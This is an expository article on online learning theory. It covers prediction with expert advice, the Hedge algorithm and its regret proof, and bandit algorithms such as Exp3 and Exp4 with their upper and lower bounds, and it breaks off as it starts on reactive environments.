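# Choosing among experts when choices have consequences: how it differs from prediction with expert advice, and what regret can be guaranteed

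## What is prediction with expert advice, and what does it guarantee?

Prediction with expert advice is a model of repeated decision-making from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners which act, see the result and adjust. In every round, several experts each recommend something, and the learner decides whom to follow. For example, an investor might pick among fund managers every morning, or a forecaster might consult ten weather models before issuing one forecast each evening. The learner wants a small total loss over many rounds but does not know beforehand which expert is worth following. An expert can be any strategy that produces a recommendation, whether or not it is skilled. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard monograph on the subject, allows an expert to be a black box with private information.

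Unlike ordinary statistics, prediction with expert advice assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. They may follow a fixed rule, arise at random, or be chosen by an opponent who wants the learner to fail. Without a probability model there is no expected error to minimise, so the theory compares the learner's performance with that of the experts. Its central result is that a simple algorithm can do nearly as well as the best expert on every possible sequence of outcomes.

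### The protocol

The experts are numbered from 1 to $N$ and the rounds from 1 to $T$. The "environment" is everything outside the learner that affects the losses. Each round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The experts give their advice, and the environment settles a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 for each expert $i$. The learner cannot see these losses yet.
2. The learner chooses probabilities $p_t(1), \dots, p_t(N)$ that add up to 1, draws one expert at random with those probabilities, and follows it.
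3. The learner suffers the loss of the expert it followed, and sees the losses of all $N$ experts.

Losses range from 0, a perfect result, to 1, the worst possible. Some problems are easier to describe with rewards, where higher is better, and the formula $r = 1 - \ell$ converts between the two.

In step 3, the learner finds out how every expert did, including those it ignored. This condition is called full information. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the stock market as the classic example. An investor who holds three stocks can still see the closing price of every other stock and work out what any other portfolio would have earned that day.

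In many problems the learner can take a weighted average of the experts' advice instead of picking one expert at random. If two models forecast a 30% and a 60% chance of rain and the learner trusts them equally, it can forecast 45%. When the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses, averaging the advice gives a loss no larger than the expected loss of picking at random with the same weights. The guarantee for random picking therefore also holds for averaging.

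Some decisions, such as which of two roads to take, cannot be averaged, and for these the learner needs to randomize. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show why with two experts who predict a sequence of zeros and ones, one always answering 0 and the other always 1. If the learner's rule is deterministic, an opponent who knows it can work out each answer in advance and choose the opposite outcome. The learner then errs in all $T$ rounds, while one of the two experts errs in at most half of them. Randomizing prevents this because the opponent must set the losses before the learner's random draw.

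### Regret, and why the benchmark is one fixed expert

The loss that the learner expects in round $t$ is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by its probabilities. Adding up over the rounds gives the learner's cumulative loss, which stands beside the cumulative loss of each expert:

$$\hat L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i), \qquad L_T(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

The external regret is the difference between the learner's cumulative loss and that of the best expert:

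$$R_T = \hat L_T - \min_{i} L_T(i).$$

The word "external" distinguishes this regret from other kinds, such as internal regret, which measures how much better the learner would have done by following expert $j$ every time it followed expert $i$. A learner succeeds if its external regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$. The average regret per round, $R_T/T$, then goes to zero.

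A learner is measured against the best expert, not simply by its total loss, because no learner can guarantee a small total loss. The review *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* points out that for every learning algorithm there are sequences on which its loss grows in proportion to $T$. If all the experts are bad, a learner can do nearly as well as the best of them and still have a large loss. For example, if the best expert loses 9,000, a learner with a regret of 100 loses 9,100, which still counts as a success in this theory.

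A more ambitious benchmark would be the best sequence of experts in hindsight, which can use a different expert in each round, but this is too demanding. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two experts has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. Past rounds don't help to predict the coin, so every learner has an expected loss of $T/2$ over $T$ rounds, while the best sequence has a loss of 0. Every learner's expected regret against this benchmark is therefore $T/2$.

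Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an exact account of the benchmarks between these extremes. A plan that fixes in advance which expert to follow in each round can itself count as an expert, and the regret bound then depends on the logarithm of the number of plans. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, about $5 \times 10^{23}$ plans switch experts at most five times, and the bound proved below gives a regret of at most about 522 against the best of them. If plans may switch in every round, there are $N^T$ of them, and the bound becomes worthless because the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $T$. The simplest benchmark that still allows learning is the best fixed expert, which corresponds to plans with no switches.

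### Why following the leader fails

The obvious strategy, called follow-the-leader, is to follow whichever expert has the smallest cumulative loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a pair of loss sequences on which this strategy performs badly. The experts are A and B, and the learner starts with A because there is no leader yet.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader before the round | Loss of follow-the-leader |
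|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | none (picks A) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |

The pattern continues, with each expert taking the lead just before it does badly, so the learner suffers the maximum loss in every round from round 2 onwards. After 10,000 rounds, A has lost 4,999.5, B has lost 5,000, and the learner has lost 9,999.5. The regret is 5,000, and it grows in proportion to $T$.

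The strategy does well on calmer data. Its regret is at most the number of times the leader changes, and when the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and one expert is clearly better than the rest, its expected regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. It does badly in the example because the learner switches entirely from one expert to the other over a lead of half a unit, which is almost no evidence.

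One fix, proposed by the statistician James Hannan in the 1950s, is to add a random number to each expert's cumulative loss and follow the expert with the smallest total. With numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and $\sqrt{TN}$, the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{TN}$, which is about 632 for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds. The other fix is to change the probability of following each expert gradually as evidence builds up.

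### Hedge

The algorithm that does this is called Hedge, or exponential weights. It keeps a positive weight for each expert and has one setting, the learning rate $\eta > 0$.

- Before round 1, give every expert the weight $w_1(i) = 1$.
- In round $t$, add up the weights to get $W_t = \sum_i w_t(i)$, and draw expert $i$ with probability $p_t(i) = w_t(i)/W_t$.
- When the losses appear, set $w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$ for every expert.

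The updates multiply together, so after $t$ rounds expert $i$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$, which depends only on its cumulative loss $L_t(i)$. Each additional unit of loss multiplies the expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.043$, for example, an expert whose loss is about 16 units more than the leader's has half the leader's weight.

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly the learner reacts to losses. If $\eta$ is tiny, the probabilities hardly move and the learner keeps picking almost uniformly at random. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, Hedge turns into follow-the-leader. On the alternating sequence above, with 10,000 rounds and $\eta = 0.0235$, the probability of following the current leader never exceeds 0.503. Hedge's expected loss is about 5,029, so its regret is about 30, compared with 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

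### The proof

The guarantee is the following. For losses in $[0,1]$, on every sequence of losses,

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ turns this into $R_T \le \sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$.

The proof, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give it, tracks the sum of the experts' weights, $W_t$, over the rounds. The more the learner loses, the more this sum must shrink, but it cannot fall below the best expert's remaining weight. Together, these two facts bound the learner's total loss.

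Take the floor first. At the start $W_1 = N$, since each of the $N$ weights is 1. At the end $W_{T+1} = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_T(i)}$. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest member, which here belongs to the best expert. Writing $L^*$ for that expert's cumulative loss,

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \ge -\eta L^* - \ln N.$$

Now look at a single round. By the update rule, the sum changes by the factor

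$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an expert drawn with the learner's own probabilities. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding bounds averages of this kind: for a random number $X$ between 0 and 1 and any real number $s$, $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + s^2/8$. (The 8 comes from the fact that a number confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and half of that is 1/8.) The average of $X$ is the learner's expected loss in the round, so with $s = -\eta$,

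$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding these inequalities over all $T$ rounds makes the intermediate sums cancel on the left, and the learner's cumulative loss appears on the right:

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \le -\eta \hat L_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The same logarithm now has a lower and an upper bound. Hence $-\eta L^* - \ln N \le -\eta \hat L_T + \eta^2 T/8$, and dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives

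$$\hat L_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $\ln N/\eta$ comes from starting with no idea which expert is best, and it shrinks as the learning rate $\eta$ increases. The term $\eta T/8$ comes from reacting to noise, and it grows with $\eta$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. Each term is then $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/8}$, so the sum is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. Seldin also gives a proof that uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's and gets $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$, exactly twice as much.

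### Ten experts, ten thousand rounds

With $N = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the best learning rate is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. If the best of the ten experts loses 3,000 in total, Hedge's expected loss is at most about 3,107. This bound requires no prior information about the experts and no assumption about the outcomes.

The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. Over 10,000 rounds, it is 107 with ten experts, 186 with a thousand, and 263 with a million. It grows faster with the number of rounds. With ten experts over a million rounds, it is 1,073, which is ten times as large in total but a tenth as large per round.

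This tuning of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. A learner who doesn't know $T$ can use $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$, for which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a regret bound about twice as large, or 215 in the example. If the learner knows beforehand that the best expert will lose no more than $L^*$ in total, a different tuning lowers the regret bound to $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N} + \ln N$, which is about 24 in the example when $L^* = 100$.

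### Where the method came from, and whether a better one exists

The goal of making regret per round go to zero already appeared in Hannan's 1957 paper. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call a learner Hannan consistent if it achieves this with probability 1. Researchers in game theory, information theory and statistics then developed the idea separately, and it entered machine learning around 1990 through papers by De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman, by Littlestone and Warmuth, and by Vovk.

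Hedge is derived directly from Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which predicts zeros and ones by a weighted vote and multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a constant below 1. The algorithm makes no random draw, which weakens its guarantee. If the constant is 1/2, it makes at most $2.41\,(m^* + \log_2 N)$ mistakes, where $m^*$ is the number made by the best expert. With ten experts, the best of which makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the bound is 2,417 mistakes. Hedge, which draws at random, makes at most about 1,107 in expectation.

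In 1997, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed the worst case of predicting binary sequences in *How to Use Expert Advice*, with no assumption about how the bits arise. The same year, Freund and Schapire extended the weighted majority algorithm to arbitrary bounded losses and called the result Hedge. They also used it to derive boosting, which combines many classifiers that are barely better than guessing into an accurate one.

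No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ rate in general. If every expert's loss in each round is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of everything else, then any learner's expected loss is $T/2$, and so is each expert's. But the expected loss of the best of the $N$ experts in hindsight is below $T/2$ by an amount that approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ as $T$ and $N$ grow, which matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best expert's loss is on average about 77 below 5,000, so every learner has a regret of at least about 77 on some sequence. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most about 107.

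The gap between 77 and 107 reflects the small number of experts. *Near Minimax Optimal Players for the Finite-Time 3-Expert Prediction Problem* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon) puts the worst-case regret of exponential weights at 47% above the optimum for two experts and 39% above it for three. These differences are constant factors, so regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, which is what matters over long periods.

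### When losses depend on past choices

An environment is oblivious if its losses do not depend on the learner's past choices, so the whole table of losses could have been written down before round 1. The weather, for example, does not respond to forecasts. An environment is reactive if the losses in a round may depend on the learner's earlier choices, as when a rival in a game watches the learner and adapts. Many papers call a reactive environment an "adaptive adversary" or "nonoblivious opponent".

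Hedge's bound holds in both cases. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the $N$ losses of one round after the environment has settled them, and the update rule uses the same $N$ numbers. No step depends on how the environment chose the losses, so the inequalities still hold if a rival chose them in response to the learner's last fifty moves. The only restriction is that the environment must settle each round's losses before it sees the learner's draw for that round.

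A reactive environment's losses depend on the learner's random draws, so they are random too. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show in a general lemma that if a learner's probabilities depend only on past outcomes and not on its own past draws, any regret bound it has against every oblivious environment also holds against every reactive one. The lemma applies to Hedge because its weights are functions of the experts' losses.

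The lemma also bounds the loss the learner actually suffers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, bad luck in the draws adds no more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ to the expected loss. For 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence this is about 152, so in the running example the actual regret is at most about 259 with that probability. Over a long game, this extra term is of the same order as the bound on expected regret.

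Hedge's bound therefore still holds when the environment reacts to the learner, but the benchmark means something different. The quantity $L_T(i)$ adds up expert $i$'s losses in the rounds as they occurred, and the learner's own choices shaped those rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi define regret so that it measures what a different action would have brought if the environment "did not change its action". If the environment does adapt, following expert $i$ from the start would have led to other rounds with other losses. Policy regret compares the learner with that alternative history, and Hedge's bound does not cover it.

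### The two assumptions

The result depends on two conditions that practical problems often break. One is that the learner sees every expert's loss after each round, since Hedge needs those losses to update its weights. An investor can see them, but a doctor who gives a patient one treatment learns only how that treatment worked. With this limited feedback, called bandit feedback, Hedge cannot perform its update.

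The bound is also only as useful as its benchmark. When the learner's choices don't affect later losses, the benchmark shows what the learner could have achieved by following one expert. Seldin mentions forecasts of congestion on a network link, which stop being accurate once operators use them to reroute traffic. A company choosing among pricing strategies has the same problem if competitors remember last month's prices, so it can't infer from low external regret how one strategy would have performed over a year.

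## What does it cost to see only the outcome of the expert one follows?

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the choice it made. If this is the only change from prediction with expert advice, so that the environment is still oblivious, sublinear regret is still possible. However, with $K$ options, the smallest regret an algorithm can guarantee rises from order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ to order $\sqrt{TK}$. If many experts choose among a few actions, this regret depends mainly on the number of actions, and adding experts raises it only slightly.

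The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler plays one of $K$ machines in each round and never learns what the others would have paid. Earlier work had almost always assumed that each machine pays out according to some probability distribution. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, let an adversary set the payoffs instead. Their more practical example is a sender who picks one of several network routes for each packet of data and learns the transmission cost of that route only.

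### Why the learner has to explore

In the simplest case, each expert always recommends the same action, different from every other expert's. Choosing an expert is then the same as choosing an action, so "option" can mean either.

Suppose option A has a loss of 1 in the first round and 0 in every later round, while option B has a loss of 1/2 in every round. A learner tries A, then B, and from then on picks the option with the lower average loss so far. Having seen A lose 1 and B lose 1/2, it picks B in every remaining round. After 10,000 rounds it has lost about 5,000, while always picking A would have lost 1. With bandit feedback, the learner can discover that A has improved only by trying it again, whereas with full information it would have seen A's losses drop to 0 and switched within a few rounds.

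The learner therefore has to explore, sometimes picking options that look bad in case they have improved or its early estimates were wrong. But every round spent on a poor option adds to the regret, so the learner has to divide its rounds between exploration and exploitation, or following the option that has looked best so far.

### Estimating the losses that the learner did not see

Although the learner cannot see all the losses that Hedge's update requires, it can estimate them. If it picks option $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, its estimate of that option's loss is

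$$\hat\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if the learner picked } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner can always compute this, since it needs a loss only for the option it picked. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner picked something else. If the learner picks an option one time in ten, each loss it sees there has to count ten times. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the learner's random draw is the true loss:

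$$p_t(i)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)} + \bigl(1-p_t(i)\bigr)\cdot 0 = \ell_t(i).$$

This technique, importance weighting, gives estimates that are right on average but very noisy, and the noise grows as the probability of choosing an option shrinks. For an option with a loss of 0.6 and a 0.1 probability of being chosen, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.6 but its standard deviation is 1.8.

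### Exp3

Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is Hedge run on these estimates. It has one setting, the learning rate $\eta$. For each option $i$, it keeps a running total $\hat L(i)$ of estimated losses, which starts at 0.

1. In round $t$, pick option $i$ with probability $p_t(i) = e^{-\eta \hat L(i)} / \sum_k e^{-\eta \hat L(k)}$.
2. Suffer and observe the loss of the chosen option.
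3. Divide that loss by the probability of the choice, and add the result to the chosen option's total. Leave all other totals as they are.

With ten options, 10,000 rounds and $\eta = 0.0068$, each option starts with a probability of 10%. If the first option chosen has a loss of 1, its estimated total loss rises by 1/0.1 = 10 and its probability falls to about 9.4%, while the probability of each other option rises to about 10.07%. The algorithm explores without a separate exploration rule, because a loss on the chosen option raises the probability of all the others.

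The 1995 version worked with rewards and made the learner pick uniformly at random in a small share of rounds. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$, and in 2002 they improved the dependence on $T$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Stoltz noted in 2005 that the uniform picks are unnecessary, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

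### Where the factor K comes from

The guarantee for Exp3 against an oblivious environment is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2},$$

and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$ turns this into $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. For a fixed learning rate, the proof that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give comes down to the steps below. They follow the proof for Hedge, with estimated losses in place of true ones.

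Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights $e^{-\eta\hat L(i)}$ at the start of round $t$. As before, the final sum is at least as large as the weight of any single option $k$, so

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \ge -\eta \hat L_T(k) - \ln K.$$

In a single round, the sum changes by the factor $\sum_i p_t(i)e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}$. The proof for Hedge used Hoeffding's inequality here, which requires losses between 0 and 1, and the estimates can be much larger than 1. A cruder inequality still works: $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for every $x \ge 0$. Together with $\ln(1+y)\le y$, it gives

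$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le -\eta\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2.$$

Adding up the rounds, combining the two bounds and dividing by $\eta$ yields

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i) - \hat L_T(k) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2.$$

On the left-hand side, only the chosen option has a nonzero estimate, and multiplying that estimate by the option's probability gives the loss the learner suffered. The first sum is therefore the learner's actual total loss. The estimates are unbiased, so the average of $\hat L_T(k)$ is option $k$'s true total loss. The left-hand side is therefore, on average, the learner's regret against option $k$.

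Bandit feedback increases the sum of squares on the right. If the learner picks option $i$, the inner sum equals $\ell_t(i)^2/p_t(i)$, which is at most $1/p_t(i)$. This happens with probability $p_t(i)$, so option $i$ adds at most $p_t(i)\cdot 1/p_t(i) = 1$ to the average, however small its probability is. The $K$ options together add at most $K$ per round. With full information, the corresponding sum is $\sum_i p_t(i)\ell_t(i)^2$, which is at most 1. The noise in the estimates thus multiplies the second term of the bound by $K$.

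### Ten options, ten thousand rounds

With $K=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, Exp3's bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. Hedge's bound with full information is about 107, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that no better bound holds for that algorithm in general. The ratio of the two bounds is $2\sqrt{K}$, or 6.3, where the $\sqrt{K}$ comes from the missing information and the 2 from the cruder inequality. Exp3 needs $4K$ times as many rounds, or 400,000, to bring its guaranteed regret per round down to Hedge's 0.011.

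If the learner does not know $T$ in advance, it can use $\eta_t = \sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ in round $t$, and the bound rises to $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 960.

These bounds are all on the average regret over the learner's random draws. The actual regret of Exp3 can be much larger, because a single estimate can be enormous if the option picked had a tiny probability. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, Exp3.P, that controls this by adding a small bonus to the estimated reward of every option, larger for options with smaller probabilities, and by making a few uniformly random picks. Its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 99% confidence in the running example this is about 4,280, compared with 259 for Hedge, so the guarantee is only useful for longer games.

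### No algorithm can avoid the factor K

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every learner there are losses on which its expected regret is at least $\sqrt{TK}/20$. They hide one slightly better option among identical ones. In each round, the better option has a loss of 1 with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Every other option has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

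If one option is better than the others by $\varepsilon$ per round on average, detecting this takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, just as it takes many tosses to notice that a coin is slightly unfair. The learner gets one observation per round, so over $T$ rounds at least one of the $K$ options is observed at most $T/K$ times. If that option is the better one and $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$, the learner cannot reliably find it, because $1/\varepsilon^2$ is then about $T/K$. The learner picks other options in a constant share of the rounds and loses $\varepsilon$ more each time on average, for a regret of order $T\varepsilon = \sqrt{TK}$. With full information, the learner would observe every option $T$ times and could miss only an advantage of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

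This argument gives a weak bound for small $K$. With ten options, even the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound of only 64 on the regret, below the lower bound of 77 that already holds under full information. But with 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, every learner with bandit feedback has a regret of at least about 785 on some sequence, while Hedge with full information guarantees a regret of at most 186.

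The upper bound for Exp3 is larger than this lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Audibert and Bubeck removed this factor in 2009 with a family of algorithms called INF, the best of which have regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$. These algorithms make an option's probability fall as a power of its estimated loss instead of exponentially, so the learner chooses options that look bad more often than under Exp3.

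### Many experts, few actions

With 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 11,750, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. But 1,000 experts rarely recommend 1,000 different actions. A doctor might have 1,000 rules for choosing among ten treatments. If 250 of the rules recommend the same treatment, trying it once shows how all 250 would have done on that patient.

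In bandits with expert advice, each of $N$ experts recommends one of $K$ actions in each round. The learner sees the advice, takes an action and observes the loss of that action only. An expert's loss is the loss of the action it recommended. An expert may instead recommend a probability distribution over actions, and its loss is then the average loss under that distribution. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best expert.

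The standard algorithm is Exp4, a version of Exp3 that uses expert advice. It keeps a probability $q_t(j)$ for each expert $j$, equal at the start, and proceeds as follows.

1. Receive the advice, and give each action $a$ the probability $p_t(a)$, the sum of $q_t(j)$ over the experts that recommend it.
2. Draw an action with these probabilities and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of the action. Add the result to the total of every expert that recommended the action, and leave the other totals unchanged.
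4. Recompute the experts' probabilities from their totals, as in Exp3.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 experts recommend an action, and their combined probability is 25%. If the learner takes that action and has a loss of 0.5, each of the 250 experts gets an estimated loss of $0.5/0.25 = 2$, and the other 750 get 0. If the learner had instead run Exp3 directly on the experts and followed one with a probability of 0.1%, that expert's estimated loss would have been $0.5/0.001 = 500$.

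The proof for Exp3 carries over with two changes. There are now $N$ weights, so $\ln K$ in the first term becomes $\ln N$. The sum of squares is now at most $1/p_t(a)$ for the action taken, and its average is at most $K$, the number of *actions*. The regret is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \sqrt{2TK\ln N} \quad\text{with } \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{TK}}.$$

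The number of experts $N$ affects the regret bound only through the starting weights, each $1/N$ of the total. It does not affect the noise, because the learner estimates the losses of the $K$ actions and computes every expert's estimate from those. The table shows the regret bounds for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

| Number of experts | Hedge, full information | Exp3 run on the experts | Exp4 |
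|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 679 | 679 |
| 1,000 | 186 | none below 10,000 | 1,175 |
| 1,000,000 | 263 | none below 10,000 | 1,662 |

Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that the learner can handle a great many experts because the regret bound depends on their number only through its logarithm. In this example, Exp4's bound stays below 10,000 for up to about $10^{217}$ experts.

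The number of experts can be that large when each expert is a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the learner knows about the situation. If a news site distinguishes 20 types of reader and has ten articles to show, there are $10^{20}$ policies. Exp4's regret bound against the best of them is about 3,035. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the same bound for running a separate copy of Exp3 for each type of reader. Exp4 has the advantage when the learner needs to match only some of the policies, because its bound is smaller when there are fewer of them.

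Computation is harder, because Exp4 stores and updates a weight for every expert, which is impossible for $10^{20}$ of them. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this by using a subroutine that finds the lowest total loss any expert could have had on a given set of data. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ up to a factor logarithmic in $T$ and $K$, and the computation it needs grows only polynomially in $T$, $K$ and $\ln N$. Earlier algorithms of this type had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The result assumes the situations are independent draws from a distribution the learner can sample, and that the environment chooses all loss functions before play begins.

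### Closing the gap between the bounds

Exp4's bound is slightly larger than necessary. If there are as many experts as actions and each expert always recommends its own distinct action, the problem is the plain bandit problem, for which INF guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$, with no logarithm. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (Kale, 2013) removes the excess by replacing Exp4's exponential weights with polynomial ones like those of INF. The paper studies a learner that can consult only some of the experts in each round. When the learner can consult all of them, the bound is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ for $N$ well above $K$.

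The bounds proved so far improve the rate but not the constants. In *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024) give a short proof of the bound $2\sqrt{eKT(2+\ln(N/K))}$. With 1,000 experts, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 2,680, more than twice Exp4's 1,175, and it cannot be smaller than Exp4's bound with fewer than about 50,000 actions. They also prove a bound that replaces $K$ with a measure of disagreement among the experts. This measure ranges from 0, when all the experts give the same advice, to at most $K-1$, so the bound is much smaller when the experts mostly agree.

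Seldin and Lugosi proved in 2016 that every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$ on some sequence. Slivkins notes that this lower bound follows from the one for plain bandits. Suppose the game is split into $M$ blocks of $T/M$ rounds, and each block has its own slightly better action, unknown to the learner. Suppose also that there are $N=K^M$ experts, one for every way of assigning an action to each block, so that one expert recommends the better action in every block. The learner's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT/M}$ in each block, and so at least of order $\sqrt{TKM}$ in total. Since $M=\ln N/\ln K$, this is the stated bound. Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that it was the true rate, which would have meant that better algorithms were possible.

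Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, refuted the conjecture by raising the lower bound to Kale's rate. Two papers had already proved this bound for restricted learners. In the standard setup, the learner sees all the recommendations before it acts and can use them in any way, whereas a proper learner has to pick an expert before seeing that round's advice and take whatever action that expert recommends. Ito (2024), in *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the bound for proper learners. Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues proved it for a slightly weaker learner, which after acting sees only the advice of experts that could have recommended the action taken.

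| Result | Type | Setup | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and others, 2002 (Exp4) | upper | standard | $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ |
| Kale | upper | standard | $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ |
| Seldin and Lugosi, 2016 | lower | standard | $\sqrt{TK\ln N/\ln K}$ |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | lower | proper, with less feedback | $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ |
| Ito | lower | proper | $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ |
| Chase and colleagues | lower | standard | $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$ |

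Ito notes that Exp4 and Kale's algorithm also work in the proper setup, because drawing an expert and following it gives each action the same probability as drawing the action directly. Lower bounds for proper learners therefore already applied to algorithms of this kind. It remained open whether a learner could do better by looking at the advice before choosing.

Chase and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$, at least when there are twice as many experts as actions and the game is long enough. They divide the actions into about $K/2$ pairs and the experts into as many groups, and assign each group a pair to recommend from. In every round, one action of each pair has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. All the experts guess at random except one, which is right with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Trying either action of a pair shows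 how every expert in its group did, so finding out whether a group of $n$ experts contains the good one takes about $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Testing one group gives no information about the others, so the learner has to test them separately, and testing them all takes about $K\ln(N/K)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{K\ln(N/K)/T}$, the game ends before the learner has finished, and the regret is of order $T\varepsilon=\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$.

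The construction must also keep the learner from waiting until a group's advice is especially informative. The environment therefore gives a group new advice only after the learner has tried one of its actions, which makes the environment reactive. Against an oblivious environment, the lower bounds of Ito and of Seldin and Lugosi still hold, but the exact rate for a standard learner is not known. Chase and colleagues conjecture that it is the same as against a reactive one.

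## Why can a learner with small regret still do badly?

A reactive environment changes what regret means, whereas bandit feedback only raises the regret a learner can guarantee. In a reactive environment, a learner can have zero external regret and still earn about a third of what one of its experts would have earned.

### Prediction and control

In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, De Farias and Megiddo contrast a driver who chooses a route every day with an airline that sets its prices. One driver has almost no effect on future traffic, so he or she only needs to predict which route will be fast. An airline's prices can change what its competitors charge later. They call the driver's problem one of prediction and say the airline's has an additional element of control.

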